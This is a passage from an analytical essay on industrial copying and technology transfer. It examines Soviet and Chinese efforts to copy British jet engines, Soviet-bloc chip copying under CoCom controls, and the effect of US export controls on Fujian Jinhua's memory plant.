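A spy who obtains a finished blade can measure its shape, cut it open to map the passages and analyse the alloy. But he can't tell from it how fast the foundry cooled the metal, what the mould was made of, or how many castings it threw away. To learn how long his own copy will last, he has to run it in an engine for hundreds or thousands of hours, so he may wait months to find out whether a change in the process was an improvement.

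Consistent quality is also hard to achieve. A single engine has 400 to 500 blades of all kinds, according to *Jet Engine Development in China* (Collins and Erickson, 2011). If one blade in a thousand has a flaw that inspectors miss, the chance that an engine with 450 blades contains at least one flawed blade is 1 − 0.999^450, or about 36 percent.

Firms that already made good engines could learn to make single-crystal blades fairly quickly. Pratt & Whitney solved the last major problems with the blades around 1975 and had them in an approved engine by 1982. In 1981 a Rolls-Royce programme director admitted that Pratt & Whitney had control of the technology until the mid-1980s, and said that Rolls-Royce might use it in engines due in about five years. Chandrashekar and colleagues think most other big manufacturers had caught up by about 1985.

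### The Soviet copies of the Nene and Derwent

Soviet jet engines of 1946 gave aircraft a very short range, and the first all-Soviet design had failed. That year Moscow asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene engine and the smaller Derwent. The British government needed money and Soviet timber, and the Air Ministry was confident that Rolls-Royce would stay several steps ahead of any customer. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets could be making copies within three to five years. Britain sold the engines anyway, on condition that the Soviets not use them militarily, according to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*.

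The Soviets needed less time than Bevin had forecast. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), a Polish aviation history, says that the Soviet government secretly decided in February 1947 to copy both engines, and that the first ten Derwents left England on 21 March. The first Soviet Derwent ran on 31 December, nine months after that shipment, and passed a 100-hour test in September 1948. According to Smithsonian magazine, copies of the Nene were in the first MiG-15 fighters 18 months after the first Nenes arrived. By 1950 the Soviets had hundreds of MiG-15s and were building more than 200 a month.

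The early copies were worse than the originals. The Soviets did not have Nimonic 80, the British alloy for the turbine blades, and their substitute stretched in the heat. Placha Hetman reports that the factory rejected more than 30 percent of the blade castings for the Derwent copy. The engine produced about 11 percent less thrust than the original and rarely lasted the 100 hours between overhauls that its makers promised, compared with 125 for the British version. But the factory cut the labour needed for each engine from 20,000 hours to 4,700 by March 1949. An air force that needed engines quickly could use these and replace them often, though an airline would have rejected them.

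Sources disagree about whether the Soviets received technical documentation with the purchase. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says they did, while Placha Hetman says that Britain sold no licence and that Soviet intelligence obtained the documents. In either case, the engineers had about 50 engines to take apart, and they had already learned from copying German jets. The Derwent was also far simpler than a modern engine. It had a single turbine stage, and the gas entered it at 849°C, which the blades could withstand without cooling passages.

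### China and the Spey

Almost thirty years later, China tried to learn from Rolls-Royce by buying the right and the machinery to make the Spey Mk 202, the engine of Britain's Phantom fighters. MiGFlug's *Xian JH-7 Flying Leopard* dates the contract to 1975. *Powering Proliferation*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, dates the sale to 1976. According to the CSIS paper, China was expected to start producing the engine, renamed the WS-9, in about ten years, but took thirty.

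The first steps went faster than that suggests. The factory in Xi'an reportedly translated and copied 420,000 pages of documents and bought about 700 foreign machine tools and other pieces of equipment. By the end of 1979 it had assembled four engines, which passed a 150-hour endurance test, and further tests in Britain followed in 1980. But, as MiGFlug points out, a batch of the early engines consisted of parts from Britain, which are much easier to assemble than to make.

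Dates for the later steps vary widely. According to StrategyPage (2010), China started producing its own version in the late 1990s and perfected it in about 2009. China Defense Blog (2010) carried a claim by *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that the engine had become entirely Chinese-made. Holderness and colleagues say the production line turned out homegrown engines in 2013, a date that doesn't fit their own figure of thirty years.

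| Stage | Date | Years after 1976 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of a Chinese version begins | Late 1990s | About 22 | StrategyPage |
| Engine perfected | About 2009 | 33 | StrategyPage |
| All parts made in China | By July 2010 | 34 | *PLA Daily*'s claim |
| Homegrown production | 2013 | 37 | Holderness and colleagues |

These dates probably mark different milestones. China could assemble and test a Spey within about four years, but took more than twenty to make one with little British help.

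Thirty years is too long an estimate for the skill barrier alone, because the factory had few orders and China had a foreign supplier, so there was little reason to hurry. China bought the engine without having a suitable aircraft for it. The JH-7, the fighter-bomber that eventually used the Spey, entered service only around 2000, and by 2010 China had built about a hundred. Rolls-Royce also kept supplying China for a time after the Western arms embargo of 1989, because the British government interpreted the embargo as allowing components.

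StrategyPage adds that China tried to copy the Spey without Rolls-Royce's cooperation, failed, and then repaired relations with the company. If this is right, it is the best evidence in the case that documents and samples were not enough to copy the engine, but the account gives no dates or details of the attempt.

### The WS-10 and WS-15

While it struggled with the Spey, China was also developing a more modern fighter engine, the WS-10, and had plenty of foreign technology to study. In 1983 it bought two CFM56 airliner engines, which had the same core as the engine in the American B-1B bomber. The terms of sale forbade taking them apart. China later said a fire had destroyed them. Chandrashekar and colleagues think China had probably stripped them for study. In the 1990s Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and sent assembly lines and advisers. According to Holderness and colleagues,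 the WS-10 was based on what Chinese engineers learned by reverse-engineering the Su-27.

| | WS-10 | WS-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Research on components in 1980; engine project in 1989 | Late 1990s |
| First flight | 2001 or 2002, on a fighter with one Russian engine | 2022, on a J-20 stealth fighter, according to a Chinese expert |
| Readiness | Flight tests completed in 2005; in production by 2010, according to media reports | Still experimental in about 2022 |

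The WS-10 completed its ground tests in 1992 but did not fly until about ten years later. Chandrashekar and colleagues attribute the delay largely to the air force, which would not risk its single-engine J-10 on an unproven engine and had to wait for a Chinese-built twin-engine fighter. A Jane's article reposted as *OLD JANE'S ARTICLE ABOUT WS-10* also mentions a shortage of money, an accident during engine testing in 1997 and a bearing that failed in flight in July 2004.

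The designers of the engine that passed its tests in 2005 used directionally solidified blades, an older kind than single-crystal blades. Chinese laboratories had worked on single-crystal blades since the early 1980s, and American experts believed that China could make them. Chandrashekar and colleagues attribute the choice to cautious decision-making. Alternatively, the laboratories may have been able to make good single-crystal blades but not thousands of identical ones. The published papers don't show which explanation is right.

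The WS-10 finished its flight tests at about the time China was learning to make the Spey by itself. By that measure, the licence saved China little or no time in producing an engine of its own. But the licence supplied some usable engines much earlier, and the machines and training that came with it may well have helped the WS-10.

Passing a test did not make the WS-10 reliable. According to reports in 2010, it lasted only 30 hours, while the comparable Russian engine, the AL-31, ran for hundreds before an overhaul. Chinese specialists claimed at the time that more than 95 percent of turbine blades from the largest factory met quality requirements, but Collins and Erickson noted that a detailed Chinese review of manufacturing progress did not mention better reliability. Growing imports of the AL-31 also suggest that the WS-10 was unreliable. China bought four AL-31s in 2001 and was buying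 45 a year by 2011. Holderness and colleagues estimated in about 2022 that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, so an air force would need at least four times as many engines for the same flying hours.

The WS-10 did eventually reach front-line fighters. At the Zhuhai air show in 2021, China flew J-20s with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones.

The J-20 needs the more powerful WS-15 to reach its intended performance. In 2011 Collins and Erickson expected China to start mass-producing engines of this class between 2016 and 2021. *Chinese Aero Engines* (2019), from the Indian military research centre CENJOWS, described reports that the WS-15 had missed its reliability targets over hundreds of hours of testing. The engine first flew on a J-20 about 25 years after work on it began. In 2023 a Chinese engine executive claimed that it was ready for series production,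 but even if true, that would not show how long the engines last.

### The espionage cases

China also used spies to seek the knowledge its engineers lacked. Xu Yanjun, an officer of its Ministry of State Security, asked experts at Western aerospace companies for manufacturing data and invited them to give talks to Chinese engineers. Among his targets was GE Aviation's method of making composite fan blades, the large blades at the cool front of the engine. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet a GE engineer, who was by then cooperating with the FBI. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021.

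Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, took secrets about turbine seals, which stop gas from leaking around the rotating parts. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage. Holderness and colleagues date the conviction to 2018, the year of his arrest.

Holderness and colleagues say that China has not managed to use stolen information to build an independent engine industry. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who thinks that many Chinese engineers and production managers lack the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work. Markov's explanation fits the history of the Spey, but the two prosecutions are weak evidence for it. Xu went to Belgium for data that he never got, and it is not publicly known whether any Chinese turbine uses the seal designs that Zheng took. Seals and fan blades are also only parts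 of an engine, so even a skilled thief could not have built a whole engine from their designs.

We can learn more from Xu's methods than from his results. His intelligence service invited engineers to speak, which it would not have done if it had believed drawings were enough. It seems to have understood that it was short of tacit knowledge and tried to get it from the people who had it.

### Machine tools and whole engines

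A shortage of machines could in principle explain China's slow progress. According to Collins and Erickson, machining engine alloys takes about twice the usual cutting force and wears out tools up to ten times faster than machining car parts. The most advanced machines move the tool or the part along five or more axes at once. Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese factories still had to import these machines from countries including Germany, Japan and Italy.

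But China was able to import the machine tools, so a lack of them cannot have been the main reason its engines wore out so quickly. An embargo might have lengthened the delay, especially once the existing machines needed spare parts.

Russia has had nearly the opposite problem. Its engine makers kept much of their Soviet-era knowledge, but the country imported 80 to 90 percent of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019. After the West imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russian industry had to look for ways around them. A large engine factory still imported a German grinding machine in 2018. Holderness and colleagues nevertheless expect Russia's ability to produce engines to decline unless it finds another source of machinery.

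Whole engines are easier to withhold, because so few companies make them. COMAC, the Chinese state aircraft maker, powers its C919 airliner with the LEAP engine, made by a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. China is developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A. According to The China Project's *China’s real but gradual progress in developing its own jet engines* (2022), a version appeared at an air show in 2012, but ten years later the engine was still uncertified and could not power the C919 before 2025.

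In late May 2025 the United States suspended licences for exports of engine technology to COMAC. COMAC had no certified Chinese engine to use instead, so it would have had to stop building C919s when its stock of engines ran out. In the critical-path model, the time needed to obtain the input would have risen from the supplier's normal delivery time to the number of years the CJ-1000A still needed. The suspension came during a trade dispute in which China was restricting exports of rare-earth minerals. In early July, after the two governments had reached an understanding, Washington let GE resume shipments. The suspension lasted about five weeks, which was too short to test whether COMAC could manage without the LEAP, but it does show that a government can control an input another country cannot readily replace and still find the consequences of withholding it too harmful to continue.

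Refusing to sell engines is less useful against a country that can design its own. In the early 1950s the United States pressed Britain not to export the Comet airliner, for fear that the Soviets would get hold of its Avon engines and copy them. At the May Day parade of 1954, Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with engines that the Soviets had developed without an Avon. These engines used the same axial-flow arrangement and appeared to be far more powerful.

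### Growing complexity as an explanation

The Soviets copied the Nene in under two years, while China took more than twenty to master the Spey. This roughly fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that weapons have grown more complex since the late nineteenth century, and that the resulting changes in how industry produces them outweigh the help latecomers get from globalisation, dual-use components and better communications.

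Some of the evidence from engines supports them. Holderness and colleagues estimate that Chinese aircraft engines have historically lagged Western ones by about thirty years, but that the lag for ships' turbines, which use similar but less complex technology, has been closer to fifteen in recent years. Both estimates are for China, so differences between Soviet and Chinese industry can't explain why the two lags differ.

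How long copying takes seems to depend on how far the product is beyond what the copier can already make, not on complexity alone. China also needed nearly a decade to master production of the MiG-21, a 1950s Soviet fighter with a fairly simple engine, even though Moscow had transferred the engine technology. Rolls-Royce expected to need about five years to follow Pratt & Whitney into single-crystal blades, which are far more demanding than anything in the Nene. A complex product that is far beyond a newcomer's abilities may be only a small advance for an established rival.

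Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's argument in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the original. A critique in The Diplomat questions the comparison between the Dreadnought and stealth aircraft, because the battleship mostly rearranged existing technologies whereas stealth came from new research. The critique suggests precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. It also objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, even though voluntary cooperation between manufacturers may spread technology better than hacking does.

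The first objection is convincing, and it limits the argument to products that depend on new materials and processes, as engines do. The second is probably right too, but the Spey transfer shows that voluntary cooperation can also be slow.

More recent evidence is mixed. In 2025 the C919 still depended on a foreign engine, as Gilli and Gilli would have predicted, but the WS-10 powers some of China's best fighters. The WS-10 is consistent with their claim that imitation no longer saves much time, because a country can catch up eventually without having saved any. Testing the claim would require an estimate of how long China would have taken with no Spey, Su-27 or CFM56 to learn from, and nobody seems to have made one. Janes (2024), the defence publisher, judged that China still had a significant gap to close and that its reverse-engineering of foreign engines had probably not helped. It associated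 the recent gains with more independent research.

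## Checking whether the design will be obsolete: Soviet-bloc chips

The fifth check is whether a stolen design will still be worth making by the time the thief can make it. The Spey engine was still useful to China more than thirty years after it bought the design, but a computer chip of the same age would have been almost worthless. The Soviet Union and East Germany are a good test because they copied Western chips for decades, and often began producing a copy only when Western firms were already selling something better.

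### How a factory makes chips

A chip is a piece of silicon with thousands or millions of switches, called transistors, on its surface. A factory makes many chips at once on a thin disc of very pure silicon called a wafer. Workers coat the wafer with a chemical that reacts to light, then shine light through a patterned plate called a mask. Washing removes part of the coating and leaves the pattern. They can then etch the uncovered silicon, deposit metal on it, or add traces of other elements that change how it conducts. They repeat this with the next mask, which they must line up exactly with the pattern underneath. According to The CPU Shack (2025), a chip-history blog, Soviet engineers who set out to copy Texas Instruments' 1961 chips faced a process of more than 300 operations.

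A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so factories do this work in clean rooms with filtered air and use extremely pure chemicals and metals. Some chips still fail, and small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 300 steps leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, and the errors are independent, the yield, or share of chips that work, is 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. If each step leaves 99 percent undamaged, the yield is only about 5 percent. A factory with the lower yield spends about as much on each wafer, so each working chip costs it roughly fifteen times as much.

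Engineers with stolen masks and process instructions still have to find out what is ruining chips in their own factory, and they learn this more slowly if the factory makes few chips. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reported that the main American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to making chips in very large numbers, which quickly exposed the steps that caused most of the rejects.

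The thief also has to keep learning. Each new generation of chips has smaller transistors, which usually require more precise equipment and cleaner rooms. In *Out of Sight* (2008), the historian Jonathan Zatlin writes that a manufacturer had to master one level of chip technology before moving on to the next.

### Copying and smuggling

The Soviet Union based its main series of large computers on IBM's, and probably based most of its microprocessors on American ones. The CIA called copying IBM a low-risk decision, because it spared the Soviets much of the research and most of the software development. Some copies of American minicomputers could run the original programs unchanged. Soviet engineers could also design their own processors, as an American firm found when it examined one in 1978.

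Western governments tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting the necessary equipment. In November 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted sales of militarily useful goods to communist countries. In 1974 President Nixon allowed exports of somewhat more powerful computers, but banned exports of the largest ones and restricted sales of the technology for making them. Weiss led the study behind that decision and describes it in *The Farewell Dossier*.

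In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up Directorate T, a part of the KGB that collected Western science and technology through officers known as Line X. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what they brought back. He supplied 4,000 documents, and Weiss says Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of the requests it received. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives about a third a year for military industry's requests to all the collecting agencies. Requests not met one year stayed open, so both figures could be right. A National Academies panel advised caution with internal Soviet papers of this kind, and collectors presumably had reason to exaggerate their success.

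The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s, some of it free of export controls. In one year they illegally acquired 99 furnaces for treating wafers and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. According to the CIA, they equipped Zelenograd, their counterpart to Silicon Valley, from scratch with Western technology.

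The table shows how long some of the copies took. The Soviet dates come from the CIA, and the East German dates come from the encyclopaedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*.

| Western processor | Year | Copy | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 2901 | 1975 | Soviet K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | 1975 | Soviet K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | Soviet K1810 | 1983 | 5 |
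| Zilog Z80 | 1976 | East German U880 | 1980 | 4 |
| Zilog Z8000 | 1979 | East German U8000 | 1984 | 5 |

In 1985 the CIA put the general Soviet lag at four to six years for microprocessors and three to five for memory chips. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The estimates may differ partly because the CIA compared the dates when equivalent products first appeared. It said that counting quantity and quality would add several years. Firms outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be between 60,000 and 600,000.

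### Arriving two generations late

Suppose Western firms introduce a new generation of memory chip every three years, and a copier needs six years to get from theft to volume production. If he steals the first generation when it goes on sale, he reaches volume production just as his rivals introduce the third. Each generation in this period held four times as much data as the one before, so his chip holds a sixteenth as much as theirs.

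A copier can stay two generations behind if he starts work on each new chip as soon as it appears, but he needs enough engineers and equipment to run two projects at once. If he has to finish one generation before starting the next, he falls further behind. He reaches the second generation in year 12, when his rivals are introducing the fifth, and the third in year 18, when they are introducing the seventh.

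The critical-path model doesn't account for this problem because it measures only the years saved, not the product's value at the end. Kiel University's *Prize Decay for Memory Chips* shows that a new memory chip might sell for around $100 for a short time, then for a few dollars within three or four years. A copier who starts selling in the sixth year has missed the high prices and has to pay for the factory from sales at the low ones. One-megabit chips, however, became more expensive in 1987 and 1988, when American trade restrictions made them scarce.

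Anyone copying chips also needs a continuing supply of secrets. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985) observed that transferring computer technology had come to mean copying one updated version after another, and suggested that this gave the West new ways to control the process. Western governments used Vetrov's documents to disrupt the supply by expelling or exposing about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and Line X's European operations collapsed. Weiss says American intelligence also passed doctored chips to Soviet collectors, and that some of the chips ended up in military equipment.

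### East Germany's one-megabit chip

In 1977 East Germany's ruling party learned that the country's microelectronics were up to nine years behind the world's best, according to Marotz (2021). It spent heavily to catch up and assigned the Stasi, its secret police, to lay the foundations for a computer industry.

Gerhardt Ronneberger, who ran the state electronics trading company, was one of the Stasi's best buyers. He smuggled in components and silicon wafers, sometimes with false labels or bills of sale. East Germany paid 30 to 80 percent more than the usual price for embargoed goods, and some were lost before it could use them. In 1984, for example, a camper van carrying DM 660,000 worth of silicon caught fire in Erfurt, and about DM 250,000 worth was destroyed.

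In 1985 Ronneberger agreed to pay the Japanese company Toshiba DM 25 million for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips. These were then the most advanced, and East German factories were still struggling with 64-kilobit chips. Two years later the CIA revealed that Toshiba had sold the Soviets machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba, afraid of being caught breaking CoCom's rules again, offered to return 95 percent of the money if East Germany destroyed all evidence of the chip deal. Ronneberger smashed chip templates and put them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, but these were copies he had made to destroy in front of them, and East Germany kept the originals.

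Zatlin reports that each 256-kilobit chip nevertheless cost more than 566 East German marks to make. Similar chips sold in Western Europe for 18 to 54 marks at the official exchange rate. Making the East German chip therefore cost 10 to 31 times the Western price, even without counting hidden subsidies. The government sold it to factories for 17 marks.

Meanwhile, in 1986, the government had commissioned a research centre in Dresden to develop a next-generation, one-megabit chip with the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena. On 12 September 1988, officials presented a sample to East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some of the staff had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand. When East German officials showed the chip to Gorbachev, he asked when mass production would begin, and his embarrassed hosts hurried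 him away.

The Dresden centre made only small quantities of the chip. Marotz says that each chip would have cost 100 times as much as the Western equivalent, which had already been in mass production for two years. The available spending figures cover the whole industry, not this one chip. East Germany spent DM 14 billion on microelectronics, and the sector took about 7 percent of industrial investment between 1986 and 1990.

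Judged by the sample, East Germany was only about two years behind. But it began mass-producing 16-bit processors about seven and a half years after they were introduced in the United States, although its first one had appeared in 1984. The date that matters to most buyers is when they can get the chip in quantity at a price they can afford.

### Uses for an outdated copy

An outdated chip is still useful to a buyer who would otherwise have none. The CIA thought that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority projects, including military ones, that needed only a few. The shortage mainly affected other Soviet users and Soviet allies. Soviet ballistic missiles carried three computers in case one failed. Individual computers had failed in test flights, but no test was known to have failed because the set as a whole did.

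The same technology can be obsolete for one buyer and not for another. In 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a factory in Yerevan that it had built for the Soviets to make plated-wire memory, which stores data magnetically in a grid of coated wires. That same year the firm stopped making plated-wire memory, which cost far more per bit than most alternatives. But plated-wire memory resists radiation and keeps its data when the power is off, and in 1982 nine of the 17 systems on a list of American space computers still used it.

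An atomic bomb stays useful even longer. The Soviet copy of the American bomb could still destroy a city after the Americans had built better ones. Missile defence is different because its computers have to calculate fast enough to deal with an opponent's latest missiles. The CIA thought that a lack of fast computers would have seriously harmed Soviet work on missile defence. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the thief requires a fixed level of performance or has to keep up with a rival.

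### Why the copies came late

Copying guaranteed some of the lag, since work on a copy can hardly begin before the original exists. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to work out the design of an American microprocessor from a sample. The copies in the table took four to seven years, which suggests that getting the sample or producing the chip often took up much of the time.

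Designing their own chips might not have helped the Soviets much. They often spread a processor across several chips where a Western firm would have used one. The CIA attributed this to the limits of Soviet factories, and those limits would have constrained an original design just as much.

Poor materials were one of those limits. The Yerevan plant had Japanese equipment, extensive documentation, and the capacity to make 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. According to the CIA's information, poor Soviet metals were responsible, not the equipment. The plant made plated-wire memory rather than chips, so this is only indirect evidence about chip factories, but it shows that buying a plant was not enough.

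Central planning also contributed. Soviet managers met production quotas at the expense of quality and had little incentive to risk new technology. Design institutes worked separately from factories and sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the factory's equipment. But the same system had produced an atomic bomb, because Stalin could give one project first claim on everything it needed. Giving one project priority may work less well for an industry that needs reliable materials from many suppliers and has to change its methods every few years.

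A small market makes it harder to improve yields, and low yields keep chips expensive and the market small. The sources do not show which problem came first. South Korea's success suggests that a late start alone was not decisive. In 1985 Ronneberger negotiated to buy 50,000 South Korean 64-kilobit chips for about 3 marks each, half the East German price, and the manufacturer agreed to print an East German company's name on them. But South Korea had a market economy and better access to Western equipment and customers, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most.

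CoCom's effect is just as hard to isolate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of Western equipment. If so, a tighter embargo would have left the Soviets further behind. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to emphasise the equipment's contribution, although the CIA's estimate of the lag was similar.

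East Germany's experience with Toshiba points the other way, since the country had the designs, equipment and know-how for the 256-kilobit chip but still could not make it cheaply. Even there, CoCom may have contributed by making wafers and other supplies harder to get. There is good evidence that access to designs was not the main problem, but not enough to tell how many of the remaining years of delay were due to the embargo, planning, materials or the small market. The CIA expected a complete foreign factory or detailed production know-how to help the Soviets close a particular gap, though perhaps only temporarily.

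## Finding who can withhold the input: Fujian Jinhua and Micron

The effect of withholding chip-making equipment is much easier to see at the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua than in the Soviet bloc. Jinhua lost its American equipment suppliers in a single day in October 2018, when it was within months of full production. The sixth check is to find out who supplies the input, whether every supplier would refuse the thief, and how soon a refusal would take effect.

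### The agreement with UMC

Jinhua started in February 2016 with local government money and a plan to make dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the short-term memory that computers and phones use to run programs. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the market, and China had almost no experience making DRAM.

Jinhua therefore looked for a partner. In May 2016 it signed an agreement with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) of Taiwan, according to Huxiu's *Fujian Jinhua and ChangXin* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Jinhua would pay for the factory and equipment, UMC would develop the manufacturing process, and both would own the results. Construction began that July. The plan was to start production in 2018 and make 60,000 wafers a month.

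UMC was a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it had no DRAM business either. It hired people from Micron's Taiwan subsidiary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* lists the facts UMC later admitted. UMC made one of the recruits, Stephen Chen, a senior vice president and put him in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. Chen hired two more Micron employees, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential Micron files with them.

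When UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's computer, Chen approved two off-network laptops so that employees could keep using the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set limits such as the minimum distance between parts of a chip. Taiwanese authorities later searched UMC's offices, and Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. The authorities recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. That same month, Chen became president of Jinhua and took over its memory plant.

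By the first check, this theft looks much less complete than Sinovel's. UMC admitted to using one file for one purpose. That may have saved its engineers some trial and error, but they would still have had to develop most of a DRAM process. Prosecutors originally alleged the theft of several trade secrets, and it is not publicly settled how much the other files helped.

Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in the United States in December 2017, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The two companies sued Micron in China for infringing their patents. In July 2018 a Chinese court ordered Micron's local subsidiaries to stop making, importing or selling some of its products.

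### The export order

On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, its list of organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only under licence. The order took effect the next day. It covered equipment, software and technology, including re-exports from other countries, and officials were to refuse licence applications by default.

In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), the U.S. Department of Commerce justified the listing by saying that Jinhua was close to having substantial DRAM capacity. Given "the likely U.S.-origin technology" behind that capacity, Commerce said, the extra output threatened the long-term survival of American companies that supplied these chips for military systems. Lawder (2018) explained in *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*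 that if Jinhua flooded the market with cheap chips and American makers went out of business, the US military would lose a supplier.

Neither the announcement nor the formal rule accused Jinhua of theft or mentioned Micron. The law did not require an accusation of theft. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), a committee of officials from several departments can list a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a company by majority vote, without inviting public comment first, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

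A grand jury had indicted Jinhua, UMC and the three former Micron employees in September. UMC later dated the case to November, so prosecutors presumably made it public only after the export order. Commerce acted more than five years before the criminal case against Jinhua ended. AMSC, by comparison, waited almost seven years for an American jury to convict Sinovel.

### Why the plant stopped so quickly

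Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month, a twelfth of its target. To reach the target, it needed more machines and people who could install and adjust them. Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report from the plant, reports that it quickly lost both. Staff from Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, left on the day of the announcement. Two other American toolmakers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, also recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print patterns on wafers, left within days and abandoned its work on a second production line.

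Huxiu adds that suppliers stopped shipping machines that Jinhua had already ordered, and cut off phone and email contact. IBM, which had supplied the software that ran the factory, also stopped taking Jinhua's calls. A chip maker depends on its toolmakers' engineers to install each machine, advise on its use and service it, often with parts that nobody else sells. Some of these engineers were on Jinhua's factory floor every day, so Washington could withhold their help at once, whereas an embargo on a raw material has no effect until stocks run out.

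Jinhua had some stocks of imported materials, but Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that they were running out and that production was due to halt by March 2019, about five months after the order.

Jinhua also lost its process developer, UMC, which suspended research for it on 31 October and later dissolved the team. BusinessDay reported that by early 2019 more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home, and that Jinhua lacked experience in running DRAM production. UMC's spokesman had described the engineers as "a small number". The order covered goods, software and technology, but it also deprived Jinhua of much of its tacit knowledge.

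Jinhua looked for equipment in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA kept delivering machines. But a production line needs every kind of machine in the sequence, and no Chinese company could replace ASML, which makes lithography machines. Fortune (2024) reported that China's best maker of lithography machines was still a few generations behind.

Part of the speed was due to timing. In October 2022, after new American restrictions, the same three toolmakers began withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, the kind that keeps data when the power is off. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* describes dozens of technicians leaving and toolmakers pausing upgrades. YMTC kept producing, and by 2026 its two factories could together make about 200,000 wafers a month. It already had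 working production lines and staff who could run them, while Jinhua had a half-equipped factory and was still learning from its partner's engineers.

### Whether the suppliers acted together

The sixth check also covers whether one supplier's refusal will hold if others can sell the same thing. American companies had to obey the order, but ASML is Dutch. It would not comment on its dealings with Jinhua. The order also covered re-exports, so it may have applied to American parts or technology in ASML's machines, or ASML may simply have been cautious.

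Foreign suppliers did not follow the Americans so closely after 2022. The new rules stopped American engineers from servicing some machines in China, and ASML told its American employees to comply. Fortune found that ASML's Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines there, which annoyed American competitors. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had also bought American machines before the restrictions took effect. The same suppliers can therefore cut off one buyer almost completely and another only partly, depending on how far the controlling government's rules reach and whether its allies adopt similar ones.

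Suppliers also have to accept losing the business. In November 2018 Applied Materials issued a weak sales forecast, and its finance chief told analysts that chip-equipment sales would have risen from the previous quarter without the restriction on Jinhua. China complained to the World Trade Organization. Jinhua's managers expected a political rescue, because Donald Trump had lifted a similar ban on the telecoms company ZTE after Xi Jinping asked him to, but none came. Jinhua was still on the blacklist four years later, whereas Washington let engine shipments to COMAC resume after about five weeks. One difference may be that the United States lost little by cutting off Jinhua. It was a new company with few customers, and its success would have hurt Micron, an American company.

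### What the courts decided

In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, for receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the charges of conspiring to commit economic espionage and to steal multiple trade secrets, according to UMC's statement in EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement*. UMC settled with Micron in 2021. Micron and Jinhua settled in late 2023 and withdrew their lawsuits against each other worldwide.

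Judge Maxine Chesney tried the criminal case against Jinhua without a jury and found the company not guilty on 27 February 2024. According to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, she concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Jinhua's employees had said in 2018 that whatever technical skill they had came from UMC.

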